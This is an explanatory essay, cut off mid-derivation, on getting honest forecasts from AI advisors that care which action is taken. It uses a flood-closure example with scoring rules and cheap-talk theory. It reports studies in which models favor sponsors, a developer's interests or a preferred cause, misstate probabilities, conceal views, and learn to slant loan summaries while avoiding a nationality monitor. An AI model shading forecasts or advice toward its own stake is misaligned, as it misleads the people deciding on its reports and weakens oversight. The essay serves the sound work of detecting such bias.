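# Honest forecasts from AI advisors that care which action is taken

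## Forecasts, scoring rules and advisors with a stake

A probability forecast gives the likelihood of an event as a number between 0 and 1. People mostly ask for forecasts because they have to act before they know what will happen, and the advisor, whether a human expert or an AI system, may care which action they take. Statisticians and economists have known since the 1950s how to pay for forecasts so that an honest answer earns the most. Their formulas work for an advisor that cares only about the payment. An advisor that prefers one action to another can gain by reporting a higher or lower number than it believes, and the person asking can't detect this from a single number.

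Suppose a city has a market on its riverbank. Every evening the city asks an advisor for the probability that the river will flood the site the next day, and it closes the market if the answer is 0.6 or more. A fixed way of turning forecasts into actions is called a *decision rule*, and the city is the *decision maker*. The 0.6 threshold could come from the city's costs. If closing for a day loses $60,000 and a flood does $100,000 of damage when the market is open, then closing is cheaper on average when the probability is above 0.6. A gauge records whether the river floods even when the market is closed, so the city can always check the forecast afterwards.

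The advisor favors closing, perhaps because its developer also sells the city flood barriers or because its training made it strongly inclined toward caution. An advisor's *stake* is what it gains or loses from the action itself, apart from any score for accuracy. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) considers a similar case, in which a mayor will move a civic ceremony from the park to a rented banquet hall if rain is likely enough, and asks a weather forecaster who may be related to the hall's owner.

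### Why an advisor without a stake reports what it believes

A *scoring rule* is a formula that scores a forecast once the outcome is known. Let r be the reported probability of a flood, and let y be 1 if the river floods and 0 if it does not. The quadratic rule, which Brier proposed in 1950, gives a penalty of (r − y)². The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln r if the river floods and ln(1 − r) if it does not. This score is never above zero, and it falls without limit as the probability the advisor gave to the actual outcome approaches zero. Some writers treat scores as penalties and others treat them as rewards. The choice does not matter, because adding a constant to a rule or multiplying it by a positive number does not change which report is best, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. So suppose the city pays the advisor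 1 minus the Brier penalty.

The advisor's *expected score* is the average of the possible payments, weighted by what it believes. Suppose it believes that the chance of a flood is 0.55. Its expected payment for a report of r is then

0.55 × [1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.45 × [1 − r²] = 0.7525 − (r − 0.55)².

The last term is zero when r is 0.55 and lowers the payment for any other r. For any belief p, reporting r instead of p lowers the expected payment by (r − p)², a formula that also appears in *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009). The table compares the two rules with a third that looks just as reasonable, which pays 1 minus the absolute difference between the report and the outcome.

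| Report, with a belief of 0.55 | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.7500 | −0.6931 | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 0.7525 | −0.6881 | 0.505 |
| 0.60 | 0.7500 | −0.6933 | 0.510 |
| 0.70 | 0.7300 | −0.7380 | 0.520 |
| 1.00 | 0.5500 | minus infinity | 0.550 |

Under the plain-distance rule, the advisor does best by announcing a certain flood, although it thinks a dry day is almost as likely. Under a *proper* scoring rule, no report has a better expected score than the advisor's true belief. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report does worse, as with the quadratic and logarithmic rules. The difference matters to a decision maker with a threshold. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives an example of a rule that depends only on which side of a threshold the forecast falls. This rule is proper, but an advisor that believes 0.55 could tell the city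 0.05 and have the same expected score, if both numbers are on the same side of the threshold.

*Proper local scoring rules* (2011) sums up the theory in the phrase "honesty is the best policy". The theory assumes that the advisor has no stake in which action is taken. Raising the report from 0.55 to 0.60 closes the market and lowers the advisor's expected payment by only 0.0025, so even a small interest in closing can outweigh that loss. The theory also assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. The calculation held the chance of a flood at 0.55 whatever the advisor said, which is reasonable for a flood but much less so for a bank failure or an election.

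### Three ways to care about the action

The advisor with barriers to sell has an outside preference, because it would want the market shut even if nobody scored its forecasts. This is a stake in the strict sense. Boutilier analyzes such stakes by adding the expert's benefit from each decision to the expert's score, then asking what payment would make the total behave like a proper score.

An advisor can also come to prefer an action purely through its accuracy score. Suppose the city announces whether the market will open, then pays the same advisor to forecast whether anyone will be injured there tomorrow. If the market is shut, no one can be injured there, so a report of zero earns the full payment of 1. If it is open and the chance of an injury is 0.3, an honest report earns 0.79 on average, since the expected Brier penalty for an honest forecast is p(1 − p). An advisor that cares only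 about its scores now has a reason to say 0.6 about the flood, because a closed market makes the second question easy. The flood forecast alone creates no such motive, since the city asks and checks the same question whether the market is open or closed. The problem is harder when the decision maker sees an outcome only for the action it chose. Boutilier sets that case aside, but other researchers have studied it.

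A third reason is that the advisor can influence the event it predicts. Suppose that once the market is empty, the city's engineers let high water spill onto it to spare the houses downstream, which raises the chance of a flood at the site from 0.55 to 0.95. Researchers call a forecast that changes the probability of its own outcome a *performative prediction*. A report of 0.55 leaves the market open and a report of 0.95 closes it, so either report is correct once it is made. Both are *fixed points*, meaning forecasts that still match the advisor's belief after publication, but the first scores 0.7525 on average and the second 0.9525. The advisor would therefore report 0.95, making a flood more likely. That report would be honest, so "reports its true belief" is too weak a standard here. In other cases the incentive is worse. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring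 rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that the report with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point.

One advisor may have all of these motives at once. They still need to be considered separately, because a payment that cancels a known interest in barrier sales does not remove the motives that come from an easier second question or from the engineers.

### Three causes of a wrong forecast

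Suppose that a careful reading of the evidence puts the chance of a flood at 0.55, and the advisor reports 0.62. (A dry day would not show that 0.62 was wrong. Dry days should follow such a forecast 38% of the time.)

The advisor may have made an ordinary error, such as misjudging how fast rain runs off the hills. Such errors don't systematically favor closing, and over many days some will lower the forecast. Or the advisor's preference may have biased its belief, so that it looked harder for signs of high water than of low water, read ambiguous evidence as pointing to high water, and sincerely arrived at 0.62. Or it may have believed 0.55 and reported 0.62 to get the market closed. The last two cases are *motivated miscalibration*, which is forecast error that leans toward the favored action, whether deliberately or not.

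The city loses the same amount in each case, but the remedies differ. A proper score rewards an advisor for reporting its belief, so on any given evening it will reward a forecast of 0.62 that the advisor sincerely believes. It can correct a biased belief only slowly, if repeated scoring gives the advisor an incentive to reason better or helps a developer retrain it.

With AI systems, it is hard to tell a distorted belief from a misreported one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale of deception from the study of animals. Tactical deception means acting because of the effect on someone else's beliefs, as a poker player does when bluffing. Conditioned deception is a learned response that happens to mislead, as when a dog whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. They apply the scale to a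 language model that other researchers trained to summarize loan applications. The training rewarded decisions that favored certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any open mention of nationality, and the model came to describe disfavored applicants more critically. Smith and colleagues think this was more likely conditioned than tactical, because the training was so narrow, but say it would take further investigation to tell. If a flood advisor's forecasts drift upward near 0.6, it could be similarly hard to tell which kind of deception is involved.

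Smith and colleagues show that the wording of a prompt can appear to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts the model's answer elsewhere may not be a lie. For example, if the city's message mentions that closing would be a relief to everyone, the model might have raised its forecast to flatter the city, or because it took the remark as evidence about the river.

### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

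A forecast is honest if it matches the advisor's belief, and accurate if it comes close to what happens. A proper score measures accuracy over many forecasts. Forecasts are *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, for example if floods follow 70% of the forecasts of 0.7. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate.

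An advisor can have some of these properties and lack others, and the difference matters to the city. Suppose that the advisor can tell two kinds of evening apart, equally common, with flood chances of 0.9 and 0.3. If it says 0.6 every time, it is perfectly calibrated, because floods follow 60% of its forecasts. But every forecast is dishonest, and the market never opens, although it should on half the days. The forecasts are also less accurate, with an average Brier penalty of 0.24 instead of 0.15, but the city would notice only if it had a better forecaster to compare with. An advisor can also be honest but poorly calibrated, as when it reports its true belief of 0.8 on days when floods come 60% of the time. Finally, an advisor that wrongly believes 0.55 and says 0.60 to get its way may, by luck, give a more accurate forecast than if it had been honest.

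*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether language models lie, also separates honesty from accuracy. It measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts.

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to answer questions that require combining several facts. One version was rewarded only for correct answers. The other also had to state its confidence and was penalized according to the Brier score. The first answered 63.0% of questions correctly and the second 62.1%, but the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate was 0.37 for the first and 0.03 for the second. The gap was 0.53 before training, so rewarding only correct answers did not create the overconfidence, but it left much of it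 in place.

### What "payment" and "belief" mean for an AI system

A language model can't be paid, and promising it money in a prompt is a poor substitute. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe that experimenters can assume people prefer more money, but that any preference assumed for a language model is hard to justify and a credible incentive is hard to create.

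AI advisors are usually rewarded for their forecasts during training. The developer has the model forecast events whose outcomes the developer already knows, scores each forecast, and adjusts the model to make better-scoring outputs more likely. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting agent this way with a Brier reward and improved its calibration by 30–40%. Developers also reward models by choosing which versions to release, and customers do so by choosing which contracts to renew. If they prefer cautious answers, they are rewarding "close the market" whatever scoring rule was used in training.

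Training with this kind of reward does not reproduce the theory exactly. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained one model under five different strictly proper rules, using the same 7,076 questions and settings. In theory, all five reward the same report. On 965 new questions, the average calibration gap was 0.110 before training. After training, it ranged from 0.043 under the logarithmic rule to 0.095 under a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 0.5. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so chance may explain some of the spread. Even so, a theorem about which report is best for an advisor does not guarantee that a finite amount of training will produce that report.

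Researchers also disagree about whether a trained system wants its reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that it generally does not, because reward shapes a model's habits of computation during training and the model need not value the reward. A reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target* holds that this argument fails even for standard training methods because of meta-learning, in which training produces an inner process that learns. The dispute matters for the flood advisor because the city may never feed the advisor's scores back into training. An advisor that pursues scores might stop being careful when it can tell that nobody is scoring, while one with a trained habit of careful forecasting might carry on. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that different motivations can produce very similar behavior in training but very different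 results in deployment.

"Belief" is just as contested, but there is more to measure. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden number that should predict everything a model says and does about one question. They gave each model 16 prompts on each of 500 cases in three fields, including kidney disease screening. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of a model's answers predicted the rest well, and the probability a model stated when asked had over 90% of that predictive power. Weak models did much worse. In medical diagnosis tasks, Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions revealed some information that their stated probabilities left out, though little in the strongest models.

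These results make it reasonable to speak of a strong model's belief about a flood, with some reservations. In none of Smolin and Wilder's tasks could a model influence someone else's decision through its stated probability, so statement and belief may not match as closely when the model has a stake in the decision. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning they happened to follow. Two runs of one advisor can therefore honestly give different probabilities, and it is not always clear whose belief is in question. A belief should also change correctly with new evidence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule, the formula for such updates, but do far better when they can reason at length and run code.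 Smolin and Wilder grant that a skeptic can accept all of this and still deny that a model believes anything.

The city can define the advisor's belief as the number that best predicts the advisor's other answers and choices about the same river. If nobody can find such a number, honesty is "operationally undefined", in the words of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The city can still check the advisor's accuracy and calibration against the gauge readings.

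## Finding out whether an AI advisor favors an action

A city that relies on gauge readings will be slow to find out that its advisor favors closing the market. If the advisor gives a probability of 0.62 on days when the true chance of a flood is 0.55, the city needs about 200 such days before the gap reaches two standard errors. On the first day, the city can already look for a stake in the decision by checking the advisor's contracts and its answers to other questions. A stake indicates which direction of error to watch for, though it doesn't prove that any forecast is wrong. The city also needs to estimate the size of the stake to set any payment meant to offset it.

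### Who gains if the market closes

The city can start by listing how each action would affect the company that trained the model, the company that sells the forecasts (often a different one), anyone who pays either of them, and the model itself. A developer that also sells flood barriers belongs on the list. The city's own officials do too, because if voters blamed them for the last flood, they may prefer to renew an advisor that errs toward closing. Contracts and accounts will reveal many of these interests, but not a preference that the model picked up in training.

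Commercial interests are already present in ordinary assistants, with ads now running on the free and low-cost tiers of ChatGPT. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees them. Roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025 were recommendations of products and services, according to a measurement cited in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of such recommendations.

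*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a majority of the models it tested favored a company's revenue over the user's interest across many kinds of conflict between the two. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative 83% of the time, and GPT 5.1 interrupted a purchase with sponsored options 94% of the time. The effect was smaller for medical advice in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026), which tested 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. The models chose a given drug in 35% of responses when shown no ad for it and in 47.6% when shown a clearly labeled ad.

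An ad doesn't quite give a model a stake in the action, because the model earns nothing when a patient takes a drug and may have read the ad as information about the drug. The ad's influence may also be easy to remove. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats four earlier sponsorship experiments on twelve models, and a user prompt of thirty tokens (word fragments) removed the effect on all of them. This remedy does not apply to harmful sponsored products.

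A model can also favor its developer when no advertising is involved. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for research papers to help choose between an interesting job and a better-paid, duller one. Claude models described the research as more supportive of leaving when the offer came from Anthropic, their developer, than when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. One often-cited paper argues that people can reshape a dull job into a better one. Claude Fable 5 mentioned it in 50% of replies when the offer came from Anthropic and 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

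This influence works through the choice of evidence, so the list should include whoever or whatever selects the evidence. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks the user mainly about features on which a sponsored product does well. A separate program then recommends a product from the answers. That program has no information about the sponsor and recommends what the answers support, yet it can still pick the wrong product. The test used simulated shoppers, so it shows that this kind of influence is possible but doesn't measure how often companies use it. In the flood case, an intake program might ask the engineers about rain upstream but never about spare room in the reservoir. A forecaster with no stake could then still give a forecast that suits the barrier seller.

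### Making the model choose

The simplest way to find a preference that came from training is a *forced choice*, in which the model must pick one of two options, many times and in both orders. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) used this method in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a UK AI Security Institute study of five unnamed models from two companies. Each model chose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, five times per pair. The researchers ranked the recipients from these choices using the Elo method, which is also used to rate chess players. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order, so the preferences were stable enough to measure.

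The preferences also predicted advice. In fresh conversations, the researchers asked which of two recipients a user should donate to, and the resulting rankings correlated with the models' own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. The models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low. However, "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, and the prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have invited the models to use their own taste. Slama and colleagues also stress that they did not establish a cause.

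A harder test is whether a model's own side shows up in its advice when the user leans the other way. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six models. There were 50 questions each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. They began with a forced choice between two opposing answers, repeated six times, to establish the model's own side. Then, in new conversations, they used three other framings:

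- *Advocacy*: the user asks for the strongest argument for one side.
- *Hypothetical*: the user has been asked the question, leans toward one side, and wants help thinking it through.
- *Advice*: the user faces the decision personally, leans toward one side, and wants the same help.

Each question produced replies to users on both sides. Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive numbers for the side that the tested model had picked. The average of the scores for the two sides measures how far the model pulls toward its own side, and half their difference measures how far it follows the user. Asked whether governments should cancel student debt, Grok 4.6 opened with "No" whichever way the user leaned. Scores of +4 in both cases give a pull of 4 toward the model's own side and 0 toward the user's.

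In the advocacy framing, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of their own. They differed widely in the hypothetical framing, as these averages for public policy show:

| Model | Pull toward its own side | Pull toward the user's side | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
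| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Models pushed their own views least on public policy and hardest on moral dilemmas. Across all fields, hypothetical replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's side and 16% when the user leaned with it. They gave one-sided praise to the opposing position 36% and 4% of the time, respectively. Of the critical replies, 85% didn't mention that the model had a view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed its view in 42% of its critical replies, but no other model did so in more than 9%.

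Pradhan and colleagues tested whether a model can hold a preference that its replies don't show, using the three models whose internal workings they could read. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts a fact from the model's internal activity, to tell whether the model agreed with the user. On public policy, Ministral followed the user's lean almost perfectly, yet the probe identified Ministral's own side with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53. They then pushed each model's internal activity against its own side while it replied. Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76 and Ministral's also changed sign, while Muse's barely moved. A random push of the same size did not reverse the replies. In the advocacy framing, the models still argued whichever side the user requested, despite the push against their own side.

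Finding no bias in one framing is therefore only weak evidence that there is none in another. A company that tests its advisor only by asking it to argue both sides would pass all six of these models. The probe could help, but a customer who rents a model through an interface can't run it. Other language models did all the scoring. Each framing used a single prompt template, so different wording might change the numbers.

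This evidence concerns advice on questions with no correct answer, so no later event could show that a reply was wrong. The models also gave no probabilities. Criticism of the user's position may also have been good advice. A model's view about student debt is a preference over actions, but it does not necessarily lead the model to misstate a fact.

When the city asks the flood advisor to choose between closing the market tomorrow and keeping it open, the question should include the probability of a flood. Otherwise, the advisor may choose closing simply because it predicts that a flood is likely. At a probability of 0.6, the city's threshold, both actions cost the same on average, so an advisor that accepts the city's costs has no reason to prefer either. At 0.5, staying open is cheaper by $10,000 on average. An advisor that consistently chooses closing at 0.5, whichever option is listed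 first and in several wordings, favors closing.

### Estimating how strong the preference is

The city can find the probability at which the advisor switches by repeating the choice at different stated probabilities. Suppose the advisor starts to choose closing at 0.4. At that probability, an open market costs the city $40,000 on average and a closed one costs $60,000, so the advisor behaves as if closing were worth an extra $20,000 to it. Or it may behave as if a flood did $150,000 of damage instead of $100,000, since 40% of $150,000 is $60,000, the cost of closing.

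The city can tell these apart by changing the costs in the question. If closing costs only $30,000, an advisor with a fixed $20,000 interest should switch at 0.1, and one that exaggerates the damage should switch at 0.2. The first advisor wants the market closed, while the second is more worried about floods than the city is.

Economists call this inferring *revealed preferences*, meaning the costs and benefits that would make sense of someone's choices. Real choices are less tidy than a single switching point, so the usual model allows for some randomness. For the flood advisor, it would be

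chance of choosing to close = 1 / (1 + e^(−(pD − C)/β)),

where p is the probability of a flood, D is the damage as the advisor weighs it, C is the weight it puts on the cost of closing, and β measures how erratic its choices are. The chance is one half when pD equals C, and it changes more sharply around that point when β is small. Multiplying C, D and β by the same number changes nothing, so choices reveal only the ratio of the costs.

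In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of this kind to medical diagnoses. Four language models read cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever or infant crying. In one conversation a language model stated the probability of the illness, and in another it chose to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They then estimated how much weight each language model put on a missed illness and on deferring, compared with a false alarm.

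The fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of the models' decisions. The costs the models reported when asked matched only 24% to 60%, and the models often exaggerated how much weight they put on missed illness. The city therefore shouldn't rely on an advisor's own account of its priorities. Telling the advisor which costs to use is only partly effective, because such instructions usually moved the models' decisions in the right direction but sometimes moved them too little, too far or the wrong way.

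The method treats the stated probability as the model's belief, a weakness that matters more for a forecaster than for a diagnostician. Suppose the flood advisor believes the probability is 0.55 but states 0.62 and chooses to close. Closing is the right choice at 0.62 under the city's costs, so the fitted costs would not reveal the advisor's stake. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors in the stated probabilities hardly changed their estimates, but motivated errors lean in one direction. They also obtained similar estimates when they elicited probabilities with different costs in the prompt. This is more reassuring, but none of those prompts gave the model an interest in how someone would use the probability.

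Supplying the probability, as in the forced choice above, avoids the problem. When Yamin and colleagues added the true probability to the prompt, the fitted costs matched 90% to 99% of decisions. But the models also deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly. A stake estimated from questions that state the probability may therefore differ somewhat from the advisor's stake when it has to work out the probability itself.

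### Slanted forecasts without a stake

A forecast can lean toward caution even if nobody, including the model, prefers caution. One possible cause is training on comparisons. Suppose the market has an equal chance of being dry or under deep water tomorrow, and no chance of being ankle-deep. A judge who knows what happened sees two of these three outcomes at a time and picks the one closer to the truth. Ankle-deep water beats "dry" whenever the water is deep and beats "deep" whenever the market is dry, so it wins half of its comparisons. The other two outcomes also win half of theirs. The *Bradley-Terry* formula, a standard way to turn wins into strengths, therefore gives all three the same strength. If the model's probabilities serve as the strengths, ankle-deep water gets a probability of one third even though it never happens.

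*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a small language model that predicted what would happen when a simulated robot pushed a cube. Nine of the twelve possible outcomes were hazards. At first, the model's hazard probabilities were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on new layouts. Training on truthful comparisons then moved 33 to 43 points of probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 simulated variants of the situation. Collecting more comparisons didn't help. Training on the same comparisons with a different formula, which took the judge's rule into account, put at most 1.4 points on such outcomes.

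The distortion also led the model to reject safe pushes when it used a safety threshold chosen before this training. In situations from its training, it lost about 3 points of utility per decision compared with the formula that knew the judge's rule. When the researchers excluded physically impossible outcomes, about 29 points of the shift remained, but the average loss of utility fell below 1 point. They tested only one simulated task and one small model. Developers usually train assistants on comparisons of whole replies instead of outcomes, so the size of the effect may be different in those assistants.

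A flood advisor with this flaw could overstate the risk and look just like one that wants to sell barriers. Giving the advisor a probability and making it choose an action would help tell them apart, because the flawed advisor would then have no reason to favor closing.

An advisor's wording can also change a decision when the advisor has no stake in it. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, asked people with medical training to answer exam questions before and after reading a model's analysis. The analyses raised overall accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%. But when participants began with the right answer, they switched to a wrong one 5.6% of the time even though the model's answer was correct. Some said that a particular phrase, or a vivid mention of possible harm, had changed their minds. If the city acts on the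 advisor's explanation as well as its forecast, it should examine both.

### Whether a preference reaches the probability

Preferences that strongly predict a model's advice can have little effect on answers that someone can check. Slama and colleagues also gave their five models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that a correct answer would win money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no relationship. The differences were below 1 percentage point. For one of the first two models, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks with software tools, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

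They suggest that training to be helpful may override weak preferences. Another possible reason is that a yes-or-no question can be answered from a passage, while the answer to a question about donations is partly a matter of taste. A forecast falls somewhere in between. What the river does will eventually settle the question, but nothing in the conversation would reveal that the forecast had shifted from 0.55 to 0.62.

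Experiments on wishful thinking come closer to forecasting, and they mostly found no bias. Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, varied how desirable an outcome was in probability games, natural disasters and sports. Only two models rated desirable outcomes as more likely, and only when they played a character in a sports scenario. In logical problems, the bias appeared only when the prompt told the model to feel hopeful. These experiments tested whether models imitate a human bias about outcomes, but an advisor with a stake in closing may want a forecast above 0.6 without wanting a flood.

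Betley and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that an AI model's preference can change the probability it gives. A user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked for the chance that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years. The researchers changed only the company's name, and collected 1,000 answers for each model, company and wording. When the company was Anthropic, three Claude models gave probabilities 2.3, 3.2 and 6.5 percentage points lower than for other companies. Two GPT models showed no bias toward OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 1.2 points higher for Google. The Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest, but rarely said that it had affected their answer.

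Some of the models treated the question as partly about the named company, which could justify a small difference. That justification is weaker in a second test, where the user asked for the chance that *any* company would reach human-level AI with language models by 2035. The user also quoted a post that was skeptical of such models and had one company tagged at the end. Claude Opus 4.7's probability was about 3.2 points higher when the tag was Anthropic, and Gemini's was about 3.9 points lower when the tag was Google.

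Shifts of this size matter mainly near a threshold. Betley and colleagues ran another experiment that had a threshold, though it asked for quantities instead of probabilities. A user asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that a bet with a friend depended on it. If the answer was above a certain number, they would donate to a good cause, and if it was below, to a bad one. Other runs swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so an unbiased model should give an answer that favors the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. Adding the instructions that Anthropic uses in its chat service cut the bias of two Claude models by more than half. The city should therefore test the advisor with the same instructions and interface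 it will use for real forecasts.

Like the flood advisor, the model answering the giraffe question knows which answers lead to which action. But nobody can count the spots, so the experiment can't show how much less accurate the bias made the answers. The AI bubble question asks for a probability but has no stated threshold. Its answer also won't be known for years, and a single outcome could not show whether the lower or the higher forecast was better. The flood gauge would make it possible to measure a model's preference in advance, ask it for probabilities that would trigger an action, and then compare hundreds of them with what happened, and none of these experiments did all three.

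## How far a stake distorts a forecast, and how payment can offset it

Until someone runs such an experiment, theory can predict how far an advisor with a known stake would shade its forecasts if it consistently pursued its own interest. This depends mostly on how heavily false reports are penalized. Without a penalty, the city may learn almost nothing from the forecasts. If the advisor is scored for accuracy, harmful misreports occur only when its true estimate is just below the threshold. A payment that also deducts the stake can eliminate these misreports, as long as the city knows how large the stake is and the advisor can't influence its own grade.

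### Advice that nobody scores

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, whether or not it is true. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows a number that the receiver does not, and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender prefers a somewhat higher action than the receiver does.

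To fit the model to the flood example, suppose the city can close any share of the market's stalls and wants that share to equal the probability of a flood. The advisor wants the share to be 0.05 higher. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual share and the one it wants. Before the advisor speaks, the city considers every probability equally likely.

If the city took reports at face value, an advisor that believed 0.30 would say 0.35. A city that expected this would subtract 0.05, and the advisor would then do better to say 0.40. Precise reports can't survive this, but vague ones can. Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing only its own behavior, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the number lies in. (One of their proofs contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and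 Sobel (1982)*. The theorem itself was correct.)

An advisor whose belief lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two messages. In the MIT lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) uses this condition to derive an equation for the boundaries. Under this equation, each interval is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2 here. At most three intervals fit between 0 and 1, with boundaries near 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth would not fit because the upper three would need widths of more than 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which total more than 1.

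The advisor can therefore say only "low", "medium" or "high", and "high" covers more than half of the scale. The city responds by closing 7%, 30% or 73% of the stalls. The city's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) is about 0.13, although the two sides disagree by only 0.05. Without advice, the error would be 0.29. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven messages, and a bias of 0.25 or more would allow only one, which is no better than silence. The vagueness hurts the advisor too. Wolitzky notes that, with squared losses, both sides prefer the equilibrium that conveys the most information.

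The original flood case is worse because the market either opens or closes, and the barrier seller wants it closed whatever the probability of a flood. Wolitzky gives this as a case in which no equilibrium conveys any information. If some message led the city to close the market, the advisor would send it every evening, so the city would learn to ignore it.

These results apply to an advisor that chooses its forecast to serve its own interests and a city that knows this. A language model trained to be honest might give an accurate forecast without being paid, and Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences had hardly any effect on answers that someone could check. But a city that relies on this habit of honesty has no protection if it fails.

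### The window below the threshold

A penalty for lying restores much of the lost information. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) adds to the cheap-talk model a cost that grows faster than the lie does, such as a fine after an audit. The sender still exaggerates, and the receiver corrects for it. The sender can't gain by switching to honest reports, because the receiver would discount those too. Reports approach the truth as the penalty grows, but the highest types always remain hard to tell apart, because reports have a maximum that limits how far the sender can exaggerate.

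A proper score is a penalty of this kind. Unlike Kartik's receiver, the flood city has announced a fixed threshold of 0.6 and does not adjust the number it receives, so the distortion is easy to calculate. The figures that follow are calculations for an imagined advisor.

Let the city pay k times the quadratic score, and let b be the advisor's stake in closing the market, in the same units. Misreporting by a distance d then lowers the expected payment by kd². An advisor that believes p, somewhere below 0.6, can get the market closed by reporting exactly 0.60. It gains by doing so if

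k(0.6 − p)² < b, or equivalently 0.6 − p < √(b/k).

With k = 100 and b = 1, the window is 0.10 wide, from 0.50 to 0.60. An advisor that believes the probability is 0.55 reports 0.60, because it gives up only 0.25 in expected score to gain 1. One that believes the probability is 0.45 would have to give up 2.25 for the same gain, so it reports 0.45. The stake doesn't change the forecast when the advisor's belief is outside the window. An auditor can look for a gap in reports between 0.50 and 0.60 and a cluster at 0.60.

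When the advisor believes 0.55, the false report costs the city $5,000 on average, because closing costs $60,000 and staying open would have cost $55,000. The loss approaches $10,000 as the belief nears 0.50. If all beliefs between 0 and 1 were equally common, the distortion would cost the city $500 per evening on average. This average is proportional to b/k, so doubling the payments halves it. The city would have to pay four times as much to make the window half as wide.

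Payments large enough to make a difference may be impractical. If closing were worth $20,000 to the company behind the advisor, a window of 0.10 would require a k of $2 million. The city could recover most of what it pays by charging a fixed fee, but the company would still have to risk very large losses on a bad forecast.

### Hiding the threshold

An advisor that doesn't know the threshold can't aim for it. Suppose that, as far as the advisor can tell, the chance of closing rises smoothly with its report r, at slope s. Raising the report slightly then gains bs per unit, while the score falls by 2k(r − p) per unit. These balance when

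r − p = bs/(2k).

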